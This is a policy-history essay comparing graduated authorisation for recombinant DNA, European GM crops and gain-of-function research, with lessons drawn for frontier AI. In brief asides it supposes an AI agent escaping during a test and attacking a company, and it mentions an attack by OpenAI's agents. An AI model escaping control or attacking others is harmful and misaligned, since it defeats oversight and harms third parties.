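About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The fullest account is by Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later that year. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a meeting that was often close to breaking down. Specialists suspected one another of trying to restrict everyone's work but their own. On the third evening a lawyer explained how a court might hold them liable for an accident, which made them more determined to reach an agreement themselves.

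On the last morning an overwhelming majority voted to end the pause and let work go ahead with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement. They included Cohen, who objected to approving it without seeing the wording, and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had also signed the Berg letter.

The central principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Precautions would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. Researchers would keep deferring the most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from highly infectious organisms. The meeting also popularised biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous.

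### How the levels worked

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement and set four levels of physical containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes these levels in plain terms.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| **P1** | Standard practice in a hospital's microbiology laboratory |
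| **P2** | Also safety cabinets for certain operations |
| **P3** | Also a constant flow of air into the laboratory, so that germs do not drift out |
| **P4** | Also airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through attached gloves, with further barriers around them |

Work with *E. coli* also had three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the DNA carrying the new gene until laboratory tests showed that the gene would survive outside special conditions at most once in 100 million times. EK3 required further tests in animals or people. NIH had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system, and by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

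Some experiments were forbidden at any containment level. Scientists could not use DNA from the most dangerous germs, transfer the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or release recombinant organisms into the environment. They also needed special permission to grow recombinants known to make harmful products in batches of more than ten litres.

The rules for bird DNA show how an experiment could move to lower containment. A scientist who wanted to study one chicken gene would usually run a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the chicken's DNA, putting the fragments into bacteria and searching for the bacteria with the right one. This required P3 and EK2, because any fragment might carry something harmful. Once the scientist had found the right bacteria, studied the fragment rigorously and gathered enough evidence that it contained no harmful genes, the work could continue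 at P2 and EK1. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), a scientist who purified the gene to 99 per cent before putting it into bacteria, and had evidence that it was harmless, could start one step lower on either the P or the EK scale.

NIH later relaxed the requirements for the whole category too. In July 1981 it exempted most experiments with K-12, so a scientist could then repeat the original shotgun experiment without meeting any of these requirements. This is a fairly pure example of graduated authorisation, because the evidence from one step determined the conditions for the next. The rules also applied to research inside the laboratory, which a rule about releasing products would not have covered.

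The highest containment level, P4, could be a serious obstacle. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to a British germ-warfare establishment to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. Gilbert recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that they spent a month in a P4 laboratory, changing all their clothes and showering on the way in and out. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that the attempt failed because of contaminated equipment. Scientists working with the company Genentech succeeded at about the same time by building the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, which allowed them to work under lighter rules.

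### Cambridge stops the research, then allows it

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, strongly opposed the research, and so did some scientists, including the Harvard biologist George Wald. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium to a total of seven months.

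The council also set up a review board of local residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Cambridge Day reported that none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months, ran the proceedings like a jury trial, and heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

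The council adopted almost all the recommendations on 7 February. The new ordinance allowed experiments up to P3 and EK2 but kept the ban on any that needed stronger containment, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* (1977). A five-member city committee would oversee the work. Mayor Vellucci had proposed a complete ban, but he voted for the ordinance after his proposal failed.

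Cambridge is the best evidence in this history that graded rules can help to avoid a prohibition. The council used NIH's containment levels to decide which experiments to stop, so low-risk work continued, and later to decide what to allow. Without the levels, a council that distrusted Harvard might have had to choose between stopping all the research and stopping none. But the NIH rules alone did not reassure residents, who accepted the research only after people with no stake in it had questioned both sides at length.

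### The bills that failed

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Johnson noted in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) that the proposals ranged from a total moratorium pending a risk assessment to licensing for researchers and laboratories. In May, the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all the research. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit tried to block an NIH experiment intended to measure the danger.

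A major bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached a final vote. Scientists had taken little interest in the legislation until February 1977, when NIH invited their leaders to read parts of the proposed bills, including those setting heavy penalties. Scientists and their professional organisations then lobbied hard, and legislators gradually lost enthusiasm, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

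Scientists mostly defeated regulation rather than bans, though. NIH could impose its rules only on work it funded, and other federal agencies soon did the same for work they funded. Private companies did not have to comply. An interagency committee had asked for a law to close this gap, and the Carter administration's bill, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced and then heavily revised, began as an attempt to do so. Counting every failed bill as a ban prevented by graded containment would therefore exaggerate the 
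success of containment.

A breach of the rules came to light during these debates. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researcher destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was technically worse and, by one account, less safe. The laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. The breach harmed nobody and the bills still failed, but it showed that even leading scientists might break the rules and that NIH relied heavily on them to report violations.

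### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH had admitted in its draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), that it had little evidence for its containment levels and that confidence in the precautions rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". Many of those scientists knew more about genes than about epidemics. At Asilomar, a British expert on intestinal infections had asked members of one panel whether they had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted that they had too little.

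Experts on infection had more influence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They concluded that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA would not turn it into a germ that could cause an epidemic. The research itself also produced reassuring evidence. Scientists discovered that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these interruptions, so a bacterium that picks up a raw fragment of animal DNA will often be unable to make the protein that the gene encodes. In 1979 researchers reported on the NIH experiment that opponents had tried to block. They had fed mice K-12 carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected.

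NIH could not act quickly on new evidence because its 1976 guidelines included no procedure for changing them. Within six months, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision, but revising them took about two more years of hearings, drafts and legal review. The December 1978 version lowered most containment levels, exempted the safest experiments and allowed anyone to propose further changes. NIH then revised the rules about every three months. It also added people from outside science to its advisory committee and required each university's safety committee to include at least two people from outside the university.

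In 1981 David Baltimore, who had also signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by making the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee instead voted 17–3 in February 1982 for a simpler version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Did graded containment prevent a ban?

Fredrickson believed the guidelines helped. While NIH was preparing them, opponents in several communities were threatening to seek local regulation or prohibition if federal standards were not issued soon. Fredrickson was defending an important decision of his own, but events in Cambridge support the claim that local politicians wanted standards they could adopt. Several other cities, along with New York State and Maryland, later made the NIH guidelines compulsory.

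The containment levels deserve less credit for the absence of accidents. Talbot noted that by 1983 scientists had produced millions of recombinant clones, and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard. If K-12 was as harmless as the evidence suggests, most of those experiments would have been safe at P1. The record shows that the early estimates of risk were too high, at least for this strain, but it is little evidence of how well P3 laboratories would have contained something dangerous.

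The rules were also never tested by a disaster. If people near a university had fallen ill from a recombinant germ in 1977, Congress could have taken up a moratorium bill it already had, and several committees were holding hearings. NIH could have withdrawn the laboratory's funding, but nobody knows whether that would have been enough to prevent a moratorium. Careful licensing did not save Germany's reactors from closure after an accident in Japan. The main alarm over recombinant DNA came before any harm and faded as the estimated danger fell. A technology whose risks turned out to be greater than expected would probably have a very different history, even under the same rules.

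NIH could enforce its guidelines without a law because most of the scientists depended on federal grants. Companies were doing little of the research at first, and later many complied voluntarily. Some asked NIH for permission to exceed the ten-litre limit, and it approved large-scale production of human insulin and several other proteins. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so a government that wanted similar control would need legislation, which Congress failed to pass for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

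The pause may have caused some of the backlash. Fredrickson thought the scientists' caution was right but that it gave rise to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation". People who heard that biologists had stopped their own experiments could reasonably conclude that the experiments were frightening. But Harvard's neighbours might have been angrier if they had learned of the risks from a newspaper while the work was under way. There was no similar place where scientists stayed silent, so the two effects cannot be separated.

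Graded containment therefore probably made some local bans less likely and shorter, but there is little evidence that it prevented a national ban. Falling estimates of risk and effective lobbying could explain the lack of one almost as well.

### What the scientists left out

Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban policy who had sat on the Cambridge review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists kept control by defining the debate. They treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety, which they were qualified to solve. This excluded questions about who should own the technology, whether anyone should alter human genes and how armies might use it.

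The record of Asilomar supports much of this. Berg chose the final guest list, almost all of them leading molecular biologists, and no organisation sent representatives. At the opening session, Baltimore excluded biological warfare and the alteration of human genes from the meeting's scope. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter calling for public participation and a longer moratorium. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

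The historian Susan Wright extended the criticism to the relaxation of the rules. She argued that scientists reduced a wide range of possible hazards to one question, whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and then used the reassuring answer to justify relaxing the rules more generally. Risks to laboratory workers and from other organisms received less attention, while growing commercial interest added to the pressure for weaker rules. Descriptions of the Falmouth workshop give this argument some support. Fredrickson wrote that K-12 was unlikely to become an "epidemic pathogen", but Talbot, another NIH official, reported a consensus that it could not become a pathogen at all, a much broader claim.

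Berg later replied that safety was the urgent question in 1975 and that the participants had little time. Fredrickson argued that critics should judge the meeting by what people knew then, and that by the same standard its defenders could not cite the later benefits or the absence of accidents. There is a good practical case for the narrow agenda, because the scientists barely agreed on containment in four days and would almost certainly not have agreed on patents or human genetics as well.

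That defends the meeting better than it defends the policy that followed, because NIH had years to take up the other questions. In June 1982 its advisory committee declined to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because an international treaty already did so. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly using genetic engineering in a large weapons programme. A clause in American funding rules would not have stopped the programme, but the committee's confidence in the treaty was misplaced. That November a presidential commission published *Splicing Life* (1982), a report on the ethics of genetic engineering in humans, after Jewish, Catholic and Protestant associations had written to the president about it.

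About 300 people from a much wider range of professions met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed many of the subjects missing from the 1975 meeting, including biological weapons, dangerous pathogens, AI and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. They produced separate appeals instead of one set of rules. This suggests that a broader agenda makes it harder to agree on rules, since the narrow one in 1975 had given NIH something it could adopt as interim rules the next day.

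The narrow agenda worked well for preventing a ban as long as the organisms stayed in the laboratory. Containment could reassure people who feared an escape, but not those who objected to releasing engineered organisms on purpose or to companies controlling them. Many European opponents of genetically modified crops later raised these objections.

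## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have changed in the laboratory, often by adding one from another species. The first to sell widely were soybeans that survive a particular weedkiller and maize that makes a protein poisonous to certain caterpillars. Graded laboratory containment could cover only the start of their development, because crops must be planted outdoors to be useful.

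European governments wrote rules for growing GM crops outdoors in 1990, before any were on sale there. The rules required evidence from each stage before the next could begin, much as supporters of graduated authorisation recommend. The European Union (EU) still approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004, although nobody had shown that an approved crop had harmed anyone's health.

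### From greenhouse to market

Governments adopted two directives on the same day in April 1990, according to biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide*. One covered work in closed places such as laboratories and greenhouses. The other, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), covered field trials and sale. Under its "step by step" principle, developers would reduce containment and enlarge their releases gradually, and only if earlier results showed that going further was safe.

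A company that had bred a caterpillar-resistant maize, for example, needed the national authority's permission to move from greenhouse work to a field trial. It had to explain how it would monitor the plants, stop them spreading and destroy them in an emergency. The authority had 90 days to reply, and the company could not start planting without written consent. If new evidence of risk appeared, the authority could change, suspend or end the trial. After the trial, the company had to report its results.

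To sell the maize, the company submitted those results with a fuller risk assessment. If the national authority was satisfied, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent the file to every other member state. If none objected within 60 days, the company could sell the maize throughout the EU. When the authorities could not settle an objection among themselves, the decision went to a committee of the member states. If the committee did not back the Commission's proposal, the decision passed to the member states' ministers in the Council. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal.

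A state could also ban an approved product on its own territory under a safeguard clause. It had to give reasons, the ban was provisional, and the EU was supposed to rule on it within three months.

### Approvals stop

In April 1998 the EU approved its last GM crop before the halt, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), and approvals of all GM products had stopped by October. In June 1999 France asked the EU's environment ministers for a formal moratorium. The Independent reported that they refused after 20 hours of talks because Britain objected that a moratorium would be illegal. A British minister told parliament that the Council's lawyers had confirmed that ministers could not suspend the directive (Hansard, 1999).

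The law did not let countries formally suspend new authorisations, but Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then declared that they would have them suspended until the EU adopted rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Seven others, including Germany and Spain, promised in a separate declaration to authorise nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. Both texts appear in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). The first group's condition was easy to check, but field trials can never demonstrate that a crop has no adverse effect, however many are run. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that the result would amount to a moratorium, even though ministers could not legally use the word, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

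Council approval then required 62 of 87 weighted votes, and the five countries held 30, so they could block it. But under the directive, the Commission had to approve a product if the Council remained deadlocked for three months, so the halt also depended on the Commission. The Independent reported that the Commission had already put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a species of butterfly.

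When the Commission later tried to restart approvals, the same five countries added a law on liability for environmental damage to their conditions for ending the halt, which already included the labelling and tracing rules, according to BioWorld. By March 2003, 19 applications were waiting, ten of them to grow crops in the EU.

### How the public lost confidence

American soybeans arrived in Europe in late 1996 with GM and ordinary beans mixed. Soya is used in many processed foods, and at first shoppers could not tell from labels which ones contained GM soya. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, judged this loss of choice to be the crucial concern, more important to the wider public than the environmental risks that many activists stressed.

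GM food arrived in Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government, after years of telling people that beef was safe, had announced a possible link between "mad cow" disease (BSE) and a fatal brain disease in humans. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* also cites an earlier scandal, in which hospitals in several countries had given patients blood contaminated with HIV, and courts later convicted some of the officials responsible. Neither scandal involved genetic engineering, but when officials said that GM food was safe, many people remembered the earlier assurances about beef.

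In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on British television that rats had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems after eating GM potatoes. The institute suspended him within days. Reviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded in June 1999 that the experiment was too flawed to support any conclusion, though *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published part of it that October. The potatoes were experimental, and no authority had approved them for sale. The affair still helped set off so much press coverage that parliament's science office published a survey of it, *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000). After BSE, many people probably saw the loss of his post as evidence of a cover-up.

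Supermarkets then removed the products faster than any government could have. Iceland, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to use no GM ingredients, and larger rivals followed. Gaskell thought they did so mainly to protect their competitive position, but people in his focus groups took it as a sign that the food was unsafe: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

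One product had suggested that shoppers would accept GM food. From 1996 Sainsbury's, a large British supermarket, sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste that was cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold briskly until the company gave up GM foods in 1999. Nettleton (1999), commenting for the Institute of Food Technologists, took this as proof that campaigners had always wanted a ban rather than labels. That may be true of some campaigners. But shoppers knew the paste was genetically modified and saved money by buying it, whereas they could not tell which products contained GM soya and saved nothing on them.

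### Little to gain

In the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, the share of the "decided public" opposed to GM food rose from 39 per cent in 1996 to 53 per cent in 1999. The decided public were respondents whose answers fitted one of three common patterns. Gaskell counted as opponents those who called GM food useless, risky and immoral and did not want governments to encourage it. Only 13 per cent opposed using the same techniques to make medicines.

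When respondents without a settled view are included, opposition rose less, from 20 to 24 per cent, while support fell from 32 to 21 per cent. Four of the five countries that suspended approvals were among the five where opposition was strongest, led by Greece with 81 per cent of the decided public. But the interviews took place in November 1999, so some people may have adopted their government's position rather than influenced it.

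Many scientists and officials thought the public had misjudged the risks. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues tested this with the 1999 data in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004). They grouped 4,524 people by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of that group in favour of encouraging it |
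|---|---|---|
| **Benefit, no risk** | 14% | 81% |
| **Benefit and risk** | 18% | 52% |
| **No benefit, no risk** | 6% | 27% |
| **Risk, no benefit** | 62% | 17% |

People who saw both a risk and a benefit were about twice as likely to support GM food as people who saw neither. Opinions about risk also made much less difference to support among people who saw no benefit. If that is right, convincing the largest group that GM food was safe would have won over few of them, because they would still have seen no need for it when the shops were full of food.

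A single survey cannot prove this, because some people may have disliked GM food first and denied its benefits afterwards. Gaskell and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was tentative. They pointed out that mobile phones had also attracted health scares, yet sales kept rising because people found the phones useful. The first GM crops mostly helped farmers and seed companies, while European shoppers got the same cooking oil at roughly the same price.

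### The same crops in America

American farmers planted GM seed on millions of acres with little public protest. By the early 2000s, it produced more than half of American soybeans, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*. Regulators mostly relied on existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. Companies could sell most GM foods without a special label, which made American rules at the point of sale considerably looser than European ones.

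GM crops in the United States also survived a breach of the rules. In 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals because of worries about allergies. Food companies recalled hundreds of products and StarLink's maker withdrew it from the market, but other GM crops stayed on sale. Europe stopped approving GM crops altogether without any comparable breach.

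Perceived benefit explains part of the difference. In the surveys that Gaskell and colleagues compared, 69 per cent of Americans called GM food useful, against 46 per cent of Europeans. Trust is harder to assess. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* attributes the difference to a "trust gap" between countries. But *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that Americans and Europeans rank institutions similarly, with scientists and doctors at the top and industry near the bottom. Both could be right, because people in two countries can rank institutions in the same order even if one group trusts all of them more. America also had settled rules before the crops spread, while imported GM food reached Europe when governments there were still arguing about how to regulate it.

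### Attempts at repair

The EU responded mainly by tightening authorisation. Ministers agreed the outline of a new directive in June 1999 and adopted it in 2001. It limited approvals to ten years, required companies to monitor crops after sale and let authorities consider ethics as well as science, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*. Laws passed in 2003 added the labelling and tracing rules. The Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving a GM sweetcorn for import.

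National bans continued even after the stricter rules were in force. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to make Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg lift their bans or restrictions on eight approved products. The ministers rejected all eight proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). It was the first time they had reached the required majority against the Commission on GM products.

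The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that there had been a moratorium. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a WTO panel found in 2006 that a moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. The panel also ruled against every national ban in the case because none was based on a proper risk assessment. InforMEA notes that the panel found no sign that governments lacked the evidence to make one.

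The panel ruled on procedure and did not decide whether GM products were safe, but its ruling kept up the pressure on the EU to process applications. According to WTO (2010), the EU authorised 34 GM products between the panel's creation and December 2010, though the United States still complained of delays. Most authorisations were for imports, largely for animal feed. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize among the last approved in 1998, has been grown in Europe over the long term, mainly in Spain.

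In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make reluctant countries grow GM crops. A new directive let governments ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, without having to show that the crop was dangerous. Within months 17 countries, and regions of two others, had opted out. The directive ended many disputes and let Spain keep growing GM crops, but it also turned provisional national bans into lawful ones with no fixed end.

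### A lighter regime for edited plants

Newer methods can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, or add genes only from plants it could naturally breed with. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules applied to organisms made by the newer editing methods. The EU adopted a separate law for such plants on 17 June 2026. It entered into force a month later but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules continue until then, according to the European Commission.

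The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the two categories the law creates. NGT-1 plants have only a few changes, of kinds that ordinary breeding could have produced. Once an authority has verified this, they are exempt from the GM rules. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. Countries may also ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

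The law excludes weedkiller tolerance and insect-killing traits, which were the traits of the first GM crops, from NGT-1, however small the genetic change. Legislators want breeders to work on traits such as drought resistance, and the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) mentions low-gluten wheat. If Gaskell and colleagues were right about benefits, this is a sensible way to avoid another backlash.

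The labelling rules are riskier. Seed bags must carry an NGT-1 label, so farmers will know what they are planting, but the food needs no label. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) complained that parliament had abolished minimum rights for consumers. These plants may well be as safe as any others, but if one of them causes a scare, shoppers will be unable to avoid the rest, just as they could not avoid modified soya in 1996.

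### Whether tighter rules restored acceptance

Confidence in biotechnology as a whole recovered. A report on the 2005 Eurobarometer that TransGen hosts found that optimism about biotechnology had fallen steeply between 1991 and 1999, then returned to its 1991 level. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) reports that the general crisis of confidence had passed by then, but that entrenched views about GM food remained. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* puts reluctance towards GM food at 66 per cent in 2010 and 60 per cent in 2019. Stricter authorisation, new food safety agencies and the passing of time may have contributed to the general recovery, but stricter authorisation did not make people want GM food.

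Europeans' worry about GM food has faded more than their opposition to it. In EFSA's *Food Safety in the EU* survey (2025), pesticide residues were the most common concern about food, and GM ingredients were not among the top five. But most European supermarkets still stock very little food labelled as GM, so people have little reason to think about it. Their lack of concern is weak evidence that they would accept GM food if it returned to the shelves.

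This case is strong evidence against the idea that reducing incidents is enough to protect a technology. The approved crops had caused no demonstrated harm to health, and authorities already had the power to suspend a single product. Governments still used the system's vetoes to stop the whole technology. The directive did prevent a formal EU-wide moratorium, and products that already had approval stayed legal in most countries, but this made little difference to a company waiting to sell a new crop.

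A defender of graduated authorisation could reply that the public hardly saw the steps. Companies could rely on trials outside Europe, and the directive let each country decide whether to consult anyone about a field trial. *Uncertain World*, a 1997 report by social scientists, examined British attitudes to GM food. According to Adams, the government's chief scientist said in March 1999 that he wished he had read it earlier. Earlier consultation might have led to labels before the soya arrived, which would have answered one of the public's main complaints, but it could not have made weedkiller-resistant soya useful to shoppers.

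Experts can therefore have good reasons to trust a permit system while the public has equally understandable reasons to reject what it approves. A regulator can show that a risk is small, but people who expect no benefit may refuse even a small risk, especially if they cannot avoid it. People are more likely to accept AI where they choose to use it and find it helpful, as they did with mobile phones. If an AI agent escapes during someone else's test and attacks a company, that company is more like the shopper of 1996, because it bears a risk it did not agree to and may get nothing in return.

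## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some biologists alter viruses and bacteria to learn which changes make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope to recognise such changes if they appear in nature, and to prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics fear that an altered germ could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon. As in the attack by OpenAI's agents, the harm would begin inside a laboratory, before a regulator had any product to approve.

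This work is usually called gain-of-function research. The name is confusing because it covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, while only a small part of the field could produce a germ capable of causing a pandemic. That riskier work stopped in 2012, 2014 and 2025, the first time by the researchers' own choice. In 2026 the US government banned federal funding for it, although nobody had proved that it had ever caused an outbreak.

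### The researchers stop themselves

Late in 2011 a federal advisory board on biosecurity read two unpublished papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The board had no power to stop publication, but it asked the journals to leave out details that could help an attacker. In March 2012 it dropped that request, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

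In January 2012 the leaders of both teams and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The pause lasted a year, and the scientists ended it because some countries had met its aims and others were close. The United States was still writing its rules, so the Wisconsin team had to wait, while the Dutch team prepared to resume the work that the United States did not fund.

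In CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), molecular biologist Richard Ebright called ending the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks of the research against its benefits. An editorial in *Nature*, which had published one of the papers, agreed that such an assessment was still lacking. Ebright added that officials had promised a broad discussion like the one at Asilomar but had not held it.

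A month later the US health department set seven conditions for funding experiments of this kind on H5N1. The most important, in Epstein's view, was that the altered virus had to be one that could also evolve naturally. Otherwise scientists would be creating a danger that might never have existed without them. If the department rejected a proposal, the funding agency could not pay for it.

### Accidents lead to a second halt

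In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and may have exposed many workers. In July government researchers found live smallpox virus in a cold room, 35 years after laboratories should have destroyed or removed such samples. Another government laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu strain with H5N1.

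None of these accidents involved a germ that scientists had made more dangerous. But leading government laboratories had lost track of smallpox, which gave people reason to doubt that every laboratory could contain an altered flu virus.

Scientists disagreed about what to do. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic germs until someone had objectively assessed the risks. Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 teams, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable to compare risks and benefits accurately. That last argument also supports the other side, because scientists can't promise that an experiment will be harmless if they can't predict its result.

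On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH identified 21 affected projects. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

The halt was a moratorium set to end when a new policy was adopted. That process took more than three years and included two scientific symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, and a report from the advisory board.

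### How the 2017 review worked

The health department adopted its new review in December 2017. Suppose a virologist asked NIH for money to alter a flu strain. Scientific reviewers would judge the proposal as usual. If NIH wanted to fund it, staff would then have to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If they thought so, they would send it to a group of experts within the department.

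The group checked eight conditions, including that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question, and that the laboratory had shown it could respond quickly to an accident. NIH did not have to follow the group's advice. For H5N1 research, this was weaker than the 2013 rules, under which a rejection was final.

The review covered only enhanced pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It excluded natural viruses, however dangerous, as well as disease surveillance and vaccine production. It also did not apply to research the department did not fund.

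By September 2022 the group had examined three projects, all on influenza and all from one NIH institute, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 halt had interrupted, and the group allowed them to continue. NIH funded the third after the researchers switched to methods that would not produce an enhanced pathogen. By July 2025 the group had examined four projects, one of which received no funding.

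A low number does not prove that the review failed, since few scientists may have proposed such work after a three-year halt. The third project also suggests that a review can lead researchers to choose something safer. But outsiders could not tell whether the group was seeing everything it should. GAO found that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". The group could examine only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, so it would not see a project if NIH staff interpreted the phrase leniently.

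The department also kept the names of the group's members secret, so GAO could not check whether they had the right expertise. Officials had a serious reason for this, because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, but the department could have published the members' qualifications without their names. In January 2023 GAO recommended that the department set a clear standard for referrals and be more open about the process, but nearly three years later it had done neither.

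The federal biosecurity board also thought the definition was too narrow. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* describes a draft report in which the board proposed extending the review to pathogens that spread only moderately well. The existing wording could have excluded a virus that infected huge numbers of people but killed only a small proportion of them.

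### A pandemic of unknown origin

COVID-19 turned this argument among specialists into a national one. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a Chinese city where the United States had helped fund studies that altered bat coronaviruses. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024), but the coincidence made many people suspicious.

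The virus may have passed to people from wild or farmed animals, or a laboratory may have accidentally released either a natural virus it had collected or one its scientists had altered. Only an accident with an altered virus would be a failure of gain-of-function research, but people who talk about a "lab leak" often don't specify which kind of virus they mean.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) drew on 18 articles, reports and policies, a 2025 executive order, and interviews with eight experts. None of the written sources identified an outbreak that had definitely come from research that makes pathogens more dangerous. One expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too. In 2024, a House subcommittee had also raised the possibility of an accident.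 The eight experts were not a representative sample, so the balance of opinion among them is weak evidence of what experts in general believe, but their disagreement shows that the question was still open six years after the pandemic began.

The experts also disagreed about the benefits. Seven of the eight thought the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Scientists therefore had to justify a risk that might be enormous by citing benefits that some of their colleagues doubted.

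In February 2025 a senator introduced a bill to ban federal research grants to institutions that conduct such experiments on certain pathogens. Two bills in March instead proposed an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research. Proposals for both a ban and a stronger review were before Congress when the president acted without it.

### A stricter review that never began

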